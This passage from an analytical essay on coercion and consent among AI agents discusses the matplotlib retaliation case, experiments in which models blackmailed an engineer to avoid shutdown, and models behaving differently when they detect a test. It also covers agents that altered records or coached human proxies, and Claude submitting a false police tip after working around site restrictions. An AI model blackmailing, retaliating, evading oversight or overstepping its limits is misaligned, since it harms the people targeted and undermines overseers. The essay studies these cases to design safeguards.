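In the matplotlib case, the agent made no demand backed by a threat before it published its post. Its list of next steps included watching whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down" and documenting future incidents. Other maintainers could reasonably read this as a warning that they might be next. But Shambaugh never gave in, so the episode is best described as retaliation with an implied threat, and at most attempted coercion. If the agent had offered to delete the post in return for merging its code, Nozick's example of the slave would apply. The offer would improve on the situation the agent had created, but Shambaugh would still have to merge the code to be free of false accusations.

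Maintainers have no right to be spared harsh criticism, so under the entitlement test only the false or abusive parts of the post were wrong. The agent complained that Shambaugh had wronged it by judging the contributor instead of the code, but contributors have no right to have their code merged. The refusal also took away nothing the operator already had. Matplotlib's licence lets anyone copy the library and change the copy, so the operator could have had the faster version without anyone's permission.

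### Blackmail in experiments, and training against it

The clearest threats by AI agents come from experiments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a test in which Opus 4 acted as an assistant at an invented company. It read emails revealing that another model would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Real.gr's *AI μοντέλο απείλησε τον μηχανικό ότι θα αποκαλύψει την κρυφή του σχέση* reports that the model threatened to expose the affair in 84 per cent of runs when the replacement shared its values, and more often when it did not. It first tried milder methods, such as emailing pleas to senior staff, but the designers had arranged the scenario so that these could not prevent its replacement.

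*Agentic Misalignment*, a larger Anthropic study published the next month, gave similar dilemmas to 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, an executive planned to shut down the AI that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

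These threats meet Nozick's first two conditions, because each model stated a consequence and chose it to make refusal less attractive. They also fail the entitlement test, because the models had information about the affair only through a company's decision to let them read its mail, and the victim was entitled to expect that they would not use that information against him.

The rates are a poor guide to how often agents would blackmail people in ordinary work, partly because models may detect that a scenario is artificial. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Opus 4 blackmailed about 55 per cent of the time when it stated that the scenario was real, and 6.5 per cent when it stated that the scenario was a test. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often stated that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). A model that behaves well when it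 identifies a scenario as a test might still make threats in a situation it treats as real.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the behaviour mainly to a gap in Anthropic's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and gave the models little practice in behaving well while using tools. The researchers retrained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it misbehaved across three tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

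| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Examples that also gave good reasons for resisting | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The advice worked as well as the larger set of examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also gave the best results on a separate, broader assessment. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

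Training on close copies of the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost stopped blackmailing people in the test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A warehouse that wanted to know whether the bakery's agent would threaten anyone should therefore test it in situations that involve forklifts and unpaid invoices, because a good score on a story about an affair is weak evidence of how it would behave there.

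Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more on a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model then drew more on the fictional AIs in its original training data and less on the character Anthropic had taught it. Operators often give agents a name and personality, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, so this effect could matter outside the laboratory. Nobody can check whether it mattered in the matplotlib case, because the operator switched between models from several companies.

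Agents can also get around people without blackmail. A follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in the summer of 2026 described agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human proxy. Coaching would be particularly hard for a network to detect, since a person would apply the pressure on the agent's behalf.

### Acting without asking

An agent can also violate consent by not asking for it. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude models doing things on real websites that they should not have done. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic called most of this "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company rated the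 impact as minimal.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Late on 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. Its message, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page had not described a suspect. Anthropic thought Claude was probably producing sample text and not trying to deceive anybody.

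The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Anthropic had found it on 28 September and then stopped the automated testing behind it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

The police had invited tips only from people who might know something about a case. Nobody threatened them, but in Apeiron and colleagues' model, permission comes with a stated purpose, and an invented tip falls outside it. The victim's family and anyone an investigator might have questioned had the most at stake, and they had no say.

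Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. A list of prohibitions permits whatever its author forgot to include. Under a consent rule, the agent would have needed some evidence that the police wanted example text before it pressed the button. This would make the agent slower and less useful, because most of the web has no way to give such permission.

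For shared state inside a network, acting without asking is easier to prevent than coercion. The ledger can reject any change that lacks the required signatures, as Canton does, regardless of anyone's motives. This check doesn't catch coercion, because the coerced party has signed.

### What a network can see

A network can verify the brewery's signature and log every message between the agents, but neither would reveal a threat made by telephone, so the network can't establish that the consent meets Singh's criterion of free will.

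The matplotlib dispute left unusually good evidence because the agent linked to its attack in the same thread as the refused code. If it had sent the same accusations to Shambaugh by private email and he had given in, the project's history would show an ordinary merge approved by an authorised maintainer.

A network could have a language model scan the agents' messages for threats, which might catch crude ones. But the same message, such as "the forklift is due for a service in June", can be a threat from one lender and a routine scheduling note from another. Scanning would also require companies to show the network their private negotiations, which would take away some of their data sovereignty. And it would encourage anyone making a real threat to do so by phone instead.

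The earlier precaution of asking the owner to confirm an unpaid switch from no to yes is more promising. An honest change of mind would look the same, so such a switch justifies checking with the owner but not cancelling the agreement.

### Waiting periods and private refusal

A waiting period delays a change after everyone has signed and lets any party withdraw in the meantime. It helps most against pressure that depends on haste, such as a message telling the brewery's agent that it has 30 seconds to accept. If the owner has to confirm the change at the end of the wait, the bakery must also pressure a second decision-maker. Shambaugh was a poor target partly because the project had a policy and other maintainers, so frightening him alone might not have got the code accepted.

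A wait of three days, or even three weeks, would not remove the forklift threat, because the bakery can carry it out at any time. Waiting also delays honest changes. A network could require a wait only for changes that would be hard to undo or would put a heavy burden on somebody, and let the bakery and the florist swap afternoon slots at once.

If withdrawal is public, a threatened party may not dare to withdraw. Secret ballots address this by hiding each person's choice, so nobody can reliably reward or punish it. The network could likewise collect signatures privately and announce only whether the change passed.

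In a small group, a proposal's failure can reveal a lot about who refused it. Suppose the bakery thinks the brewery has a 50 per cent chance of refusing and each of the other three companies has a 5 per cent chance. If they decide independently, the proposal fails 57 per cent of the time, and when it fails, the bakery can be 88 per cent sure that the brewery refused. The network could reduce that certainty by randomly blocking one in five proposals that everyone had approved, but the bakery would still be 76 per cent sure, and the group would lose a fifth of its agreements.

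The bakery could also demand to see the brewery's signature. In 2005 the cryptographers Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson proposed a defence for online elections in which a voter can give a coercer a fake credential that seems to work, and the system later discards any votes cast with it. A discarded vote can go unnoticed in a national election, but the bakery would find out that the signature was fake as soon as the lorry failed to get its warehouse slot.

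Keeping the brewery's refusal secret also prevents the bakery from offering to cover the brewery's loss, and it lets a hold-out block changes without explaining why. The brewery should be able to choose whether to reveal its refusal, although the bakery might then demand that it always do so.

### Undoing a coerced agreement

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a party can generally cancel a contract if an improper threat left it no reasonable alternative. This rule closely resembles Wertheimer's two conditions. A network could adopt it, with an outside arbitrator to hear the evidence and a compensating transaction to restore the old timetable.

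The time limit for complaining should start when the threat ends. If the brewery had 30 days from signing, the bakery could prevent a complaint by keeping up the threat until the 30 days had passed. But starting the period later leaves the timetable uncertain for longer, and other companies may have come to rely on the change in the meantime. For example, the paint wholesaler may have taken the bakery's old nine o'clock slot and promised its customers morning deliveries. It did nothing wrong, and reversing the change would hurt it. The arbitrator could let the wholesaler keep the slot and order the bakery to pay the brewery compensation.

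Some results can't be reversed. If an AI agent had coerced Matplotlib's maintainers into accepting a change, they could have removed it from the next version, but not from computers where it was already installed.

Annulment also gives every disappointed party a reason to claim that it was threatened. The brewery might accept £350 a month for the early slot, find that its losses are £500, and falsely claim that it was threatened over the phone. Requiring strong evidence would stop such claims but also defeat many true ones, because people rarely make threats in writing.

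### Making principals liable

Penalties might deter coercion if somebody can collect them. Suppose the early slot is worth £12,000 a year to the bakery and victims can prove one coerced agreement in ten. Even if the arbitrator cancels the agreement whenever the brewery proves its case, the bakery expects to keep nine-tenths of the gain. A fine would have to exceed £108,000 to make the threat unprofitable. A florist could not afford to join if the network demanded a deposit that large from every member.

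The rule must also cover principals who never ordered a threat. The operator of MJ Rathbun, an agent with a combative personality, denied ordering its attack but had repeatedly told it to answer people without checking first. Holding principals liable only for their orders would reward this kind of inattention. Holding them liable for whatever their agents do in pursuit of an assigned task, as employers often are for their staff, would be simpler and would give them a reason to read a post before it goes out.

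In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent argued that a boss who corrects a worker only after the damage is done bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand. The opposite is true, because the boss who urged restraint at least tried to prevent the harm. The agent was right that there are fewer ways to discipline software than an employee, but this makes the operator's responsibility more important.

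Liability depends on knowing who the principal is. In Philadelphia, the police could complain about the delay because Anthropic had identified itself as the source. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials have since said AI companies must notify the parties affected by such incidents. That requirement would not have identified an anonymous person running an agent at home. Shambaugh has called for rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and for platforms to enforce those rules.

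A network can refuse to admit agents without a verified owner, as AgentCity does. But MJ Rathbun needed only a GitHub account and a website to attack Shambaugh, and the bakery could use the same tools against the brewery under a false name. A rival could also pose as the bakery's agent, send the brewery a threat and leave the bakery to pay the fine. So the arbitrator would need evidence linking the threat to the bakery, beyond the bakery's gain from the brewery's signature.
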